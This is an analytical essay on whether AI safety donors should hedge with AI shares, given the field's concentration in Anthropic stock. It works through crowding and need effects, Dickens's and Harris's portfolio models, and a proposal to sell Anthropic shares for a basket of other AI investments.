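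Two earlier releases of Chinese models show how an advance in AI can hurt some AI companies and spare others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares them. Both models came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek R1 was also remarkably cheap, which investors took as a sign that AI would need fewer chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost nearly as much to use as the leading American models, so it was mainly bad news for companies selling something similar.

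| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Anthropic | no figure | −1.8% |
| OpenAI | no figure | −5.0% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

Zhipu had the best model that anyone could download until Kimi K3 came out. Zhipu's shares then fell by a third in two days because a rival had made the latest advance in AI. Safety donors with Anthropic shares face the same risk on a larger scale.

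These figures can't show how much of each fall the models caused. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also selling chip shares and worrying about renewed war between the United States and Iran. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Two days of prices are also weak evidence about the long run. Taboga points out that in the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1, people used much more AI and demand for AI chips did not fall.

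### How AI share prices follow AI progress

Over longer periods, the shares that rise with AI aren't always the ones a donor would expect. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured the weekly growth of AI use through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They estimated each company's exposure, meaning how closely its shares had followed that growth after allowing for movements in the whole market. Over the five-trading-day periods surrounding 29 releases by leading AI developers, the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 1.7%. The gap shrank to 0.9% after further adjusting for the type of company.

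On this measure, the average exposure of technology companies was close to zero. AMD, which makes AI chips, had one of the most negative figures among large American companies, and the advertising software company AppLovin had the most positive. Technology shares may still rise when AI advances, because Borri and colleagues had removed the movements of the market, which technology companies dominate. But a donor who buys chip companies can't assume that they will follow AI use more closely than an index fund would. The data are limited, since OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it by software developers, and the share prices cover just two years.

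Share prices can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they have become keener to have money in the future, and the two causes are hard to tell apart. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) therefore looked at American government bonds, whose payments don't depend on AI companies' profits. Around 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, long-term interest rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

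Bond prices rise when interest rates fall, and a drop of a tenth of a percentage point adds about 3% to the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end. A donor with ordinary government bonds may therefore have had a small hedge against AI progress without intending it. Economic theory mostly predicts that AI progress will raise interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi suggest several explanations for the fall, including that AI's gains go to rich people who save a lot, but they can't distinguish between them with their data.

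The result also depends on whether the model is open, meaning that anyone can download it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) added open models, for a total of 47 models. Rates on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after releases of closed models, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after releases of open ones. The average over all releases was close to zero. Shares of big American technology companies also seemed to do worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on. If the pattern is real, the field's American AI shares would be a poorer hedge against progress by open models, most of which come from other companies.

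Investors may already pay for the protection that AI shares offer. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models people who fear that AI will make them poorer and buy listed AI shares as partial insurance. They can't buy much of the most relevant equity, because founders and early investors hold it. In the model, a 1% chance of a sudden, extreme advance in AI roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. This doesn't prove that investors think this way, but if they do, Anthropic's founders and early backers got their insurance cheaply, while a new donor would have to pay full price.

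In autumn 2026 many AI shares fell while AI kept improving. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* reports that Nvidia lost 25.5% in November, its worst month since April 2022. The Nasdaq had its worst November since 2008. Part of Nvidia's fall had little to do with AI progress, because its co-founder Jensen Huang resigned mid-month over a scandal and returned eleven days later. But an analyst in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* blamed the wider fall on fears that AI companies would not earn enough to justify their spending.

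On 30 November Anthropic published research showing that AI was making progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption. Within days the NSA, an American intelligence agency, urged a faster move to stronger encryption. This kind of advance worries safety donors. It came at the end of a month in which a portfolio of chip shares would have lost a lot of money. Anthropic's own shares rose 8.3% on 3 December, and the German site attributed the rise to the encryption news.

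Share prices depend on expected profits, while the need for safety work depends on what AI can do. The two often rise together because a more capable model is easier to sell. They diverge when companies cut prices, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have on some models, or when a competitor gives away a model that is nearly as good. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted by the reporter Andrew Moran, thought chip shares were weak because investors were moving from companies that supply computing power to those that get results from it. If so, the field's Anthropic shares are a better hedge than its chip shares, though they leave it exposed to a single company.

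### From share prices to safety work

Between 4% and 19% of the money in the table seems likely to go to safety. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving for all causes, KSL reports. If 4% to 19% of that went to safety, it would get roughly $1.5 billion to $7 billion a year. The low figure would roughly double current giving to safety.

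Other causes are already benefiting from the expected AI windfall. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in the future. Donors who expect the windfall to pay for AI safety are counting on some of the same money.

Safety's percentage could also change with the state of the world. If AI became frightening, donors might move money from malaria to safety, which would strengthen the hedge. But if Anthropic were leading, its shareholders might decide that AI was in good hands and give more to other causes. If that halved safety's percentage, the $252 billion in the best case would become $126 billion. There is no evidence yet on which way donors would go.

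### Whether the money would come in time

Anthropic's shareholders should be able to sell quickly once they are free to. Investors traded almost 380 million of its shares on 30 November alone, so a few months would probably be enough for the market to absorb the 630 million that seem likely to fund good safety work. Spending the money well would take longer. Manifund complained that grants were "very slow" and that safety funders played "funder chicken", each waiting for another to commit first.

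Suppose the decisive years for AI safety end in 2028. If giving keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, donors will give about $2.6 billion in 2027 and $4.1 billion in 2028. That is $6.7 billion in all, less than a quarter of the low total and about 5% of the high one. It would then hardly matter whether Anthropic's shares had tripled, because the field would not have spent even the money it had before they rose. The relevant funding ratio is the ratio of money spent, which could be close to one.

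Donors might manage to give faster. Alexander Berger of Coefficient said in July that "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". If giving tripled each year instead, the field would spend about $19 billion by the end of 2028, or 70% of the low total. Research groups would then have to hire and train people at a rate few have attempted.

Computing power might be easier to buy quickly. The forum writer would spend most of the field's money on it, so that AI systems could do safety research in the decisive period, and thought tens of billions of dollars could be useful. But the writer warned that money might not buy computing power by then. Everyone else would want it too, and the price would rise. Shares in companies that make chips or run data centres would protect donors against that better than Anthropic shares would.

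### Which risks the field is covered for

The field is well covered if AI advances over several years, AI companies earn large profits and Anthropic stays among the leaders. The field would then have far more money than if AI progressed slowly, and perhaps more than it could spend well.

The field has much less protection if a rival leads, and very little if AI progress doesn't make money for the companies whose shares it owns. That could happen if open models force prices down or a government takes control of the leading labs. Shares also don't help if AI advances too quickly for donors to sell them and for safety groups to use the money. The field is probably over-hedged for one kind of fast AI progress and under-hedged for several others, and a single funding ratio would hide this difference.

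Safety donors worry least about the slow world. In the illustration, the field would still have about $20 billion if AI disappointed, enough for twelve years of giving at the 2026 rate, and there would be less danger to address.

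## When one more donor should hold less AI stock than the field

The field would have about thirteen times as much money in a fast world led by Anthropic as in a slow one, but only two or three times as much in a fast world led by someone else. A donor with $1 million can't change these ratios, but she can choose the world in which her own money will be most plentiful. A short formula shows when she should choose the slow one.

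### The value of a dollar in each world

Suppose that in either world an extra dollar achieves

k × G^(−η)

Here k is the need, G is the field's funding, and η (eta) is the strength of diminishing returns. If η is 1, doubling the field's funding halves what an extra dollar achieves. If η is 0.5, doubling the funding cuts it by 29%. If η is 0, other donors' money doesn't affect what an extra dollar achieves.

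Dividing the fast world's figure by the slow world's gives the value of a fast-world dollar, measured in slow-world dollars:

need ratio ÷ (funding ratio)^η

Assume for now that prices are fair, meaning every investment pays the same on average. The donor should then want her money in the world where a dollar does more good. The field is hedged when the result is exactly 1, so that a dollar does equal good in both worlds. This happens when its funding ratio equals the need ratio to the power 1/η. Above that funding ratio, a dollar does more good in the slow world, so she should hold less AI stock than the field. The table gives the funding ratio at which the field is hedged.

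| Need ratio | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

Take the field from the first example, with $5 billion in the fast world and $1 billion in the slow one, so that the funding ratio is 5:

- With a need ratio of 2 and η = 1, a fast-world dollar is worth 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 slow-world dollars. A slow-world dollar is therefore worth 2.5 times as much, and the donor should avoid AI shares.
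- With a need ratio of 2 and η = 0.5, a fast-world dollar is worth 2 ÷ √5 = 0.89. A slow-world dollar is worth only about 1.1 times as much, so the choice hardly matters.
- With a need ratio of 4 and η = 0.5, a fast-world dollar is worth 4 ÷ √5 = 1.8, and the donor should join the field in AI shares.

In each case she should hold no AI stock at all. Her $1 million is too small to change G, so if the first dollar does more good in the slow world, the last one does too. In a note to his 2022 essay, Dickens likewise says that the right answer for a small change is either 100% or nothing.

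Nobody has measured η for AI safety. Dickens says that people in effective altruism tend to assume a value of 1, and that returns to research in most fields seem to diminish at about that rate. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's staff estimated 0.375 for global health charities by fitting a curve to projections they did not fully trust. Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013) gives a reason to expect a higher figure when donors have to hurry. A second million dollars may look much less useful than the first only because nobody has yet worked out what to do with it. In a fast world there may be no time to work that out, which would make crowding worse.

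### When AI shares pay more on average

Many AI safety donors expect AI to advance faster than other investors expect, so they think AI shares are underpriced and will do better than average.

Suppose the fast and slow worlds are equally likely. A dollar in AI shares becomes $3 in the fast world and 50 cents in the slow one, while a dollar in some alternative becomes $1.20 in both. The AI shares pay $1.75 on average, 46% more than the alternative. In the first case above, where a fast-world dollar is worth 0.4 slow-world dollars, the two investments do almost the same amount of good:

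- AI shares: ½ × 3 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.85
- Alternative: ½ × 1.2 × 0.4 + ½ × 1.2 × 1 = 0.84

AI shares earn most of their extra return when the field is already rich, so that return buys little. Moving a dollar from the alternative into AI shares gains $1.80 in the fast world and loses 70 cents in the slow one. The move is worthwhile if a fast-world dollar is worth more than 0.70 ÷ 1.80 = 39% of a slow-world dollar.

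With a need ratio of 2 and η = 1, AI shares do more good than the alternative at funding ratios below about 5.1. At a funding ratio of 2.5, AI shares would do 34% more good, but at 13 the alternative would do 44% more. So the donor's answer depends heavily on whether she expects Anthropic to lead in the fast world.

With the payoffs in the example, a field with 91% of its money in these AI shares and the rest in the alternative would have a funding ratio of 5. The best allocation for the field would be 92% in AI shares, or only 45% if η were 2.

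The result is just as sensitive to the forecast of returns. If the AI shares paid $2 instead of $3 in the fast world, their average would be $1.25, still a little above the alternative, but they would score 0.65 against 0.84. So a donor who wants to copy the field because AI shares have done well would need to believe that the shares will keep beating other investments by a wide margin, even though their prices already reflect other investors' hopes for AI.

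### Risks that a small donor can ignore

Ordinary investors dislike risk because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. A small donor has less reason to avoid risk with money she plans to give away. Suppose she can invest her $1 million in a start-up whose success has nothing to do with AI, and her stake is equally likely to end up worth $3 million or nothing. On average she would have $1.5 million to give, and each dollar would do as much good as before. She should take the bet, though most people saving for retirement should refuse it.

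Now suppose the start-up succeeds only in the fast world. To isolate the crowding effect, assume the need is the same in both worlds, with η = 1 and a funding ratio of 5, so a dollar does 0.2 times as much good in the fast world as in the slow one. The start-up's expected good is ½ × 3 × 0.2 = 0.3, compared with ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1 = 0.6 for keeping the $1 million safe. The same bet now does half as much good as keeping the money safe, because it pays off when other donors are rich and fails when they are poor.

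Writers in effective altruism saw the case for taking risks before they saw this problem. Carl Shulman's *Salary or startup?* (2012) argued that people who want to do good can gain more from risky careers. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Risk aversion* lists this among the surprising results of being indifferent to risk.

How much risk a small donor should accept depends on how quickly the whole cause runs into diminishing returns, even if her share of its funding is tiny. Christiano similarly reasoned at first that he should be indifferent to risk because his donations were tiny beside everyone else's, but he then realized that when a small donor loses money in a crash, other donors usually have too. People give more when they are richer, so if markets do 10% better, charities have about 10% more money. Most investors' wealth also moves with the market, because anyone with a risky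 but unrelated asset can spread the risk by swapping part of it for something else.

Start-ups are a partial exception. Investors want founders to keep a large stake so that the founders work hard, which leaves them with a risk they can't insure against. Most people dislike that risk, so the rewards for taking it tend to be higher, and Christiano thought altruists should see this as an opportunity.

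According to a later essay on the same forum, start-ups, especially in technology, also tend to rise and fall with the market, and more sharply than large companies do. If some donors to a cause found companies, the others should therefore hold safer investments to balance them. AI safety is an extreme case because the founders and staff of one company own most of the money.

That also changes which risks count as unique to one company. Finance textbooks treat the risk that a company loses a lawsuit or a big customer as one that investors can diversify away by owning many companies. But bad news about Anthropic alone would cut the AI safety field's funding, so safety donors share that risk. A failed drug trial at an unrelated biotechnology company wouldn't affect the field's funding, so a safety donor can take a large risk on that company if the expected return is good enough, but not on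 Anthropic.

In 2013, Christiano advised altruists to take more market risk. Shares had beaten safe bonds by about three percentage points a year, and he suspected that altruists invested as cautiously as everyone else, so a donor who took more risk would help correct the balance. AI safety donors as a group now have nearly the opposite problem, so by the same reasoning a new donor should hold less AI stock than the group does.

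The case for indifference to risk also depends on the donor being small compared with whatever she funds, not just with the field. In *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, Brian Tomasik gives the example of a new charity with few funders, where the first money may decide whether it starts at all and later hires may be less able than the first few. A donor who plans to be the main supporter of a three-person research group should make sure she has enough for its salaries before she takes risks to earn more.

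### If other donors do the same

The rule takes G as given, which is reasonable for a donor with $1 million but wrong for one with $1 billion. In the example with a need ratio of 2 and η = 1, the field has $5 billion in the fast world and $1 billion in the slow one. To hedge the field, donors would have to move $1 billion from the fast world to the slow one, leaving $4 billion and $2 billion.

Suppose they do it by selling the AI shares from the first example, where $1 becomes $1.80 in the fast world or 20 cents in the slow one, and buying something that stays at $1. Each dollar they switch leaves the field with 80 cents less in the fast world and 80 cents more in the slow one, so they would need to switch $1.25 billion. If η were 0.5, the field would be hedged at $4.8 billion and $1.2 billion, and switching $250 million would be enough. Once they had switched enough, anyone else who followed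 the rule would make the field's hedge worse.

Christiano describes a similar problem for donors who care about vegetarianism. Vegan outreach is most useful if the meat industry does well, so these donors might all want investments that pay off in that case. But if McDonald's folded and they all went broke, the cause would have no money left, and a dollar would no longer be worth less to it than if the industry had done well.

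Small AI safety donors probably don't have to worry about overshooting yet. Dickens expected in 2022 that effective altruists would take at least ten years to move from their existing investments to the best ones. The main holders of Anthropic shares could move faster than that after the lock-up ends in 2027. If the founders sold a large part of their stake and bought index funds, the funding ratio would fall within months. The donor should therefore use her estimate of what the ratio will be when she spends the money, and check it as the founders' sales become public.

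Large funders could also offset small donors' gifts. If a large funder withdrew 50 cents from safety for every dollar that small donors gave in the slow world, but nothing in the fast one, a slow-world dollar would add only 50 cents to the field's spending. Its advantage in the first case would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. If the funder withdrew 50 cents per dollar in both worlds, each gift would do half as much good, but the comparison would not change.

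G is the money that donors spend, so the funding ratio could be close to 1 if AI advanced too quickly for the field to spend its gains. With a need ratio of 2, a dollar would then be worth twice as much in the fast world as in the slow one, which seems to favour AI shares.

Holding at least as much AI stock as the field is right only if the donor can do what richer donors can't. If lock-ups, tax planning or slow committees delay richer donors and she can send money within a week, her AI shares could be very useful. But if safety groups can't hire enough good people at any price, her extra money will go unused along with everyone else's.

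### Dickens's model

The calculations so far compare two simplified worlds. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, the most detailed attempt to answer the question for AI, instead models yearly returns and their volatility. It builds on an earlier essay in which Dickens extended standard portfolio theory to people investing for a cause.

The donor in the model can sell a little of a "legacy asset", such as shares that altruists hold for historical reasons, and buy either a basket of AI shares or the best portfolio for an investor who cares only about return and risk. Dickens gives two versions of that portfolio: a global mix of shares and bonds, and a "factor portfolio", which favours cheap shares and shares that have recently risen, and also follows market trends.

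| Investment | Expected return | Volatility | Return after borrowing to reach 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mix | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 8% |

Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, or roughly how much returns swing in a typical year. Dickens assumes that the donor can borrow at 2% to buy more of a less volatile investment until it is as volatile as a riskier one. The last column shows the result, and the figure for AI shares follows from the same arithmetic. The diversified portfolios do much better because they offer more return for each unit of risk.

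In the model, the usefulness of money rises in proportion to AI progress and falls as the donor's wealth grows. This is the k × G^(−η) formula again, with AI progress as k and the donor's own portfolio as G. Dickens gives the coefficient corresponding to η as 1.5 in his main list and 2 in his appendix.

AI shares help in the model if AI progress varies a lot and the shares follow it closely. Dickens had to estimate both from indirect evidence:

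- Revenue in American industries between 1973 and 2013 had a volatility of 18% to 20% a year.
- Scores on tests of AI systems between 1985 and 2019 had a volatility of 15%.
- Forecasts of when general AI will arrive, on the prediction site Metaculus, gave 4% to 9%, depending on the method.

These three kinds of evidence average about 14%. Over five years, if the yearly changes are independent, that is roughly equivalent to a need ratio of 1.9 between two equally likely worlds. The full range of 4% to 20% corresponds to need ratios of about 1.2 to 2.6. So the need ratio of 2 in the worked examples is close to Dickens's estimate, and a ratio of 4 is well above the range.

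He measured the link between share prices and progress as a correlation, which runs from −1 (always opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Across American industries, an industry's share prices and its revenue had a correlation of 0.21, which fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the movements of the whole market. An index of chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests between 2008 and 2021, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. Starting the S&P 500 calculation in 2012 made its correlation negative, so even these low figures are uncertain.

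He concluded that a simple basket would reach at most 0.3 and that 0.5 was a reasonable upper limit for a clever one. A bank might design a contract that paid out exactly when AI progress sped up, but he expected it to cost too much.

AI shares did worse than the factor portfolio even on optimistic assumptions, but better than the global mix if their correlation with AI progress reached the level in this table.

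| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares win |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Less than 10% | No plausible level |

Dickens also tried a version in which money grows until powerful AI arrives, by which point the problem must be solved. He could find no reasonable inputs to it that favoured AI shares.

He explains the weak results by comparing the donor with a baker. If wheat is the baker's only cost and she makes a 10% profit on sales, a 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out about half her profit, so she has a strong reason to buy protection. But if AI progress is 5% faster than expected, a safety donor's money becomes only about 5% more useful. The baker can also buy contracts that follow the price of wheat exactly, while no investment follows AI progress so closely.

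### What would reverse his result

The most practical exception is for donors who can't borrow much. The diversified portfolios do better mainly because Dickens's donor borrows to buy more of them. Dickens thinks that donors who face strict limits on borrowing should probably mission hedge at the margin. Many people face such limits, because an ordinary American brokerage account lets a customer borrow at most about a dollar for each dollar of her own, and she would need to borrow $2.33 per dollar to reach 30% volatility with the global mix.

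Some donors who could borrow that much would be unwise to do so. By Dickens's own estimate, a well-diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value at its lowest point during the Great Depression, and about 70% in 2008.

If borrowing cost 4% instead of 2% and nothing else changed, the leveraged global mix would return 7.3% a year, slightly less than the 7.6% from AI shares. Higher interest rates also raise the likely return on bonds, so the mix's return would fall by less than this.

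AI shares would also look better if they beat the market. Under fairly unfavourable assumptions about volatility and correlation, they would need to beat it by one percentage point a year to be a better choice than the global mix, and by ten to be a better choice than the factor portfolio. Dickens points out that buying them for this reason is ordinary profit-seeking, not mission hedging. The distinction matters less to a donor deciding what to buy, but a forecast that AI shares will beat the market is open to the usual doubts about such forecasts.

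His figures for AI progress come mostly from the past, and progress could become much less steady before powerful AI arrives. A donor with AI shares might then make a lot of money and still have time to spend it. He thought this possible if the change took years, but he put the chance of a fast change at 70%.

Buying AI shares might also help AI companies grow, which would be a reason against mission hedging. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that each dollar invested in an average listed American company adds about three cents to the company's size, and less for the largest companies. This effect is too small to decide the question for a donor with $1 million.

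The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how useful money is in each world. Dickens admits he more or less made it up, and he puts a 20% chance on having missed a critically important consideration. The relationship between shares and AI progress has probably changed too. In 2022 he could only test chip companies and broad indexes, and he complained that AI was a small part of what Google did. Anthropic now sells almost nothing but AI, so its shares may follow AI progress more closely than anything he tested, but the field already owns Anthropic stock.

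### Where the field's holdings enter

The donor in Dickens's model starts with half her money in the diversified portfolio, half in the legacy asset and none in AI shares. Dickens acknowledges that the legacy asset should perhaps represent the combined legacy investments of all effective altruists. He sets its correlation with AI shares at 0.7, but says the true figure might be a bit higher because effective altruists tend to own technology companies. Other donors' AI holdings affect the result only through this correlation.

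Jonathan Harris, who founded the Total Portfolio Project, a group that studies how altruists should invest, offers a way to put them in. In *When to diversify?* the good a donor does is the money she ends up with multiplied by what each dollar achieves. If the two tend to rise together, she does more good on average than either figure suggests. The gain works like an extra yearly return, which the post calls the mission-correlated return:

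correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of what a dollar achieves

The post estimates this return for three examples and warns readers not to take the figures literally:

- A risky company that makes up 30% of all the money devoted to effective giving: −10% a year, with a range from −24% to −2%.
- AI shares for a donor who cares only about AI risk: +1% a year, with a range from 0.4% to 3%.
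- Shares in the rocket company SpaceX for a donor who cares only about how people govern space: +8% a year, with a range from 5% to 13%.

Harris's method gives the same answer as the two-world calculation. If AI shares pay $3 or 50 cents, and a fast-world dollar is worth 0.4 of a slow-world dollar, the mission-correlated return is −$0.54 for each dollar invested. Adding this to the average payoff of $1.75 gives $1.21, just above the alternative's $1.20.

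The +1% estimate for AI shares uses inputs from Dickens's research and counts only the need effect, while the −10% is a crowding effect. The two can be combined using the formula for what a dollar achieves, k × G^(−η). For small changes, its percentage change is the percentage change in the need minus η times the percentage change in the field's funding. An investment's total value to the donor is therefore its ordinary return, plus its mission-correlated return from the need, minus η times its covariance with the field's money. Covariance measures how strongly two things move together, taking into account the size of their swings.

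This shortcut closely reproduces Dickens's results against the global mix. With his starting portfolio and a coefficient of 2, AI shares give up 4 percentage points of return, but their lower overlap with what the donor already holds makes up 2.7 of those points. For the need effect to make up the other 1.3, the correlation must be 0.22 if the volatility of AI progress is 20%, 0.29 if it is 15%, and 0.43 if it is 10%. Dickens's thresholds are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5. A coefficient of 1.5 would give much higher thresholds, so he probably used 2.

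If his starting portfolio were instead like the field's, with 85% in AI shares and 15% in the global mix, and nothing else changed, the overlap that gave AI shares an advantage of 2.7 points would give them a disadvantage of 5. AI shares would then be 9 points behind before counting the need effect. Even if AI progress had a volatility of 20%, they could not catch up, because that would require a correlation of 1.5 and no correlation can exceed 1.

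The choice is closer for a donor who can't borrow. She compares AI shares that return 7% with a global mix that returns 5%, and because she is small, she can ignore risks that the field doesn't share. The table shows the advantage of AI shares in percentage points a year, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between AI shares and AI progress and Dickens's average of 14% for the volatility of progress.

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
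|---|---|---|---|
| Extra return | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Need effect | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Crowding effect | −2.1 | −4.2 | −8.5 |
| **Total** | **+0.9** | **−1.2** | **−5.5** |

AI shares are the better investment only if η is below about 0.7. The need effect is the same +1% that Harris estimated, but the crowding effect is at least twice as large in every column. At η = 1, need would have to swing by 30% a year, more than twice Dickens's average, for AI shares to do as well as the alternative. Over five years, that corresponds to a need ratio of about 5.

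The table treats all AI shares as alike, with a volatility of 25%, but the field mostly owns one company, Anthropic, which is more volatile. If Anthropic's volatility were 50% a year, and its correlation were 0.6 with the donor's AI shares and 0.5 with the global mix, the crowding effect at η = 1 would be 4.5 points instead of 4.2. The effect would be much larger for a donor who bought Anthropic itself.

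A donor who follows these figures and avoids AI shares would no longer be hedging in the usual sense. Another of Harris's posts, *Mission correlation, more than just hedging*, distinguishes how bad the world is from how much a dollar achieves in it, which people often confuse. An investor does more good on average by having more money in worlds where a dollar achieves more, whether or not those are the worse worlds. If they are the worse worlds, the investment also narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes, which is hedging. If they are the better ones, it widens the gap, which Harris calls mission leveraging.

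Because the field is so heavily invested in AI, a dollar may well achieve more in the slow world, which is also the safer one. If so, holding less AI stock would do more good on average but leave slightly less money for safety in the more dangerous world. A donor who cares especially about the worst outcomes might hold more AI stock anyway and accept a somewhat lower average. But with $1 million against the field's billions, she would barely change the gap between the two worlds.

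## The proposal to sell Anthropic shares and keep other AI investments

A donor who wants less of the field's risk can avoid buying Anthropic shares, but people who already own them have to decide whether to sell. A 2026 forum post, written before the listing, argued that they should sell most of the shares meant for charity soon after the lock-up ends and put the money into other AI investments. The post was about longtermist giving, which aims to improve the very long-run future and includes AI safety.

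The writer gave two reasons for the proposal. The first is that other AI investments can return more, mostly through leverage (borrowing to invest). The second is that donors as a group hold so much Anthropic stock that an extra dollar is worth less in worlds where the company does well. The writer thought the first reason was about five times as important as the second, though some of the writer's collaborators disputed it.

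Selling Anthropic shares and keeping other AI investments would preserve the bet on AI but remove most of the bet on which company wins. The proposal's writer thought that donors starting from scratch would put only a small part of their money in Anthropic, although they might borrow to invest more in it.

### What the overexposure costs

The writer built a numerical model to compare an extra dollar in Anthropic with one in other AI investments that don't closely track Anthropic. The model gives both the same expected return, so any difference comes from other donors' holdings, not from leverage. The writer warned that some of the model's inputs were unstable and that nobody had yet tried to find faults in it.

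A simpler calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose AI advances quickly, and Anthropic and a rival are equally likely to lead. The figures for Anthropic and the field come from the earlier illustration, and the basket's figures are chosen to give the same average return.

| | Anthropic leads | A rival leads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.75 |
| Basket of other AI shares | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 1.75 |
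| Field's safety money, if nobody sells | $252 billion | $64 billion | $158 billion |

If the need is the same in both worlds and η is 1, a dollar achieves about four times as much in the world where a rival leads as in the other. The basket pays more in that world, so a dollar invested in the basket does 89% more good on average than a dollar invested in Anthropic. If η is 0.5, it does 37% more.

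The basket could return less than Anthropic and still be the better choice. If it rose by half in both worlds, its average would be 1.5 instead of 1.75, but a dollar in it would do 49% more good than a dollar in Anthropic at η = 1 and 12% more at η = 0.5. So the second reason may be enough on its own, and the collaborators who doubted the first could still support selling.

As a group, donors should not sell all their Anthropic shares. If the field kept a sixth of its $89 billion in Anthropic and put the rest in the basket, it would have $156 billion in both worlds. That agrees with the writer's "small fraction", but it depends on the basket doing well when a rival leads. If the rival were a private company or a Chinese one, a basket of American shares might not rise.

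The advantage also disappears if the field can't spend its gains in time, because safety groups would then receive about the same amount whichever company led. The swap doesn't protect the field against AI disappointing either, since Anthropic and the basket would probably lose value together.

Another forum commenter gave a simpler reason to sell early. Several companies are now close to the front, but one could make a breakthrough and pull far ahead. An Anthropic shareholder who sells before that happens gets a price that still reflects the chance that Anthropic will be that company.

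### Whether money does more when Anthropic leads

So far the calculation has assumed that safety work is equally useful whichever AI company leads. The writer considered whether Anthropic's success would make safety work more or less useful, apart from making donors richer, and found effects in both directions.

Safety groups might find it easier to get access to the best models if Anthropic made them. Donors could then more easily pay for safety research done by AI systems, which would make money more valuable. On the other hand, Anthropic would probably do some of the easier safety work itself, leaving harder and less promising projects for donors. Donors might also want to pay AI companies to do particular safety work internally, which would achieve less if the leading company was already inclined to do it.

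The commenter who expected one company to pull ahead thought the second effect would be stronger. If Anthropic led, it would at least be trying to act responsibly. If Meta, xAI or a Chinese company led, donors might wish they had spent more on regulation and international agreements while they could.

The writer expected money for longtermist work beyond safety to be slightly more useful if Anthropic was in the lead. Such work tries to make the future better if humans keep control of AI, so it matters more when they are more likely to keep it. The writer thought Anthropic's lead would make human control a little more likely. But Anthropic might also be most likely to beat other AI companies if powerful AI arrived soon, and an early arrival would make human control less likely.

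The writer concluded that all this mattered too little to affect the decision to sell. The share price is an imperfect sign of whether Anthropic is leading, and someone who swaps Anthropic for other AI shares is betting on more than that. The writer had not considered how the timing of powerful AI or government regulation might change the answer.

In the illustration, the writer is right that the field should start selling. At η = 1, Anthropic shares would match the basket only if a dollar were about four times as useful when Anthropic leads, and none of the effects above seems nearly that large. These effects matter more for deciding when to stop selling. The field's best Anthropic holding would rise from 17% of its money to 27% if a dollar were 20% more useful when Anthropic leads, and fall to 4% if it were 20% less useful. Both are far below the current holding of about 90%.

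### What selling would do to the price

At the writer's request, Claude quickly estimated that selling 10% of the company evenly over the six months after the listing would lower the share price by about 8%. The writer also called this figure unstable and thought other considerations mattered much more.

The founders, who together own about 10% of the company, can't sell that fast because of the lock-up. If the price falls in proportion to the number of shares sold, selling all 630 million shares that seem likely to fund good safety work would lower the price by about 3%. The price would fall gradually, so the sellers would lose about half that on average, or $1.1 billion out of $79 billion. On 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose by five times the full 3%.

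Other shareholders would lose money too, and raising money would become more expensive for Anthropic. But much of this will happen whatever donors decide now, because most of them will eventually have to sell their shares to pay for grants.

The writer also worried that investors might lose confidence if the co-founders sold most of their shares, and that the founders might need the shares to keep control. Founder LLC's special share has since dealt with the worry about control. It is still unclear how investors would react to a large sale, because Dario Amodei sold only 1.4% of his holding in the listing.

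Shareholders have a tax reason to donate shares rather than sell them first. An early employee who paid very little for her shares would owe tax on nearly the whole sale price, but a charitable account that received the shares could sell them with little or no tax. The proposal is therefore easiest to carry out with shares already in such accounts, if the accounts' managers allow the sale.

### Whether other AI investments would return more

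The writer's first reason is harder to support. When a reader asked which leveraged investments would do better, the writer admitted not knowing the best ones and didn't expect to persuade anyone. As a minimum, the writer offered the examples of Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, options on a fund of chip companies, AI shares bought with borrowed money, and Value Aligned Research Advisors.

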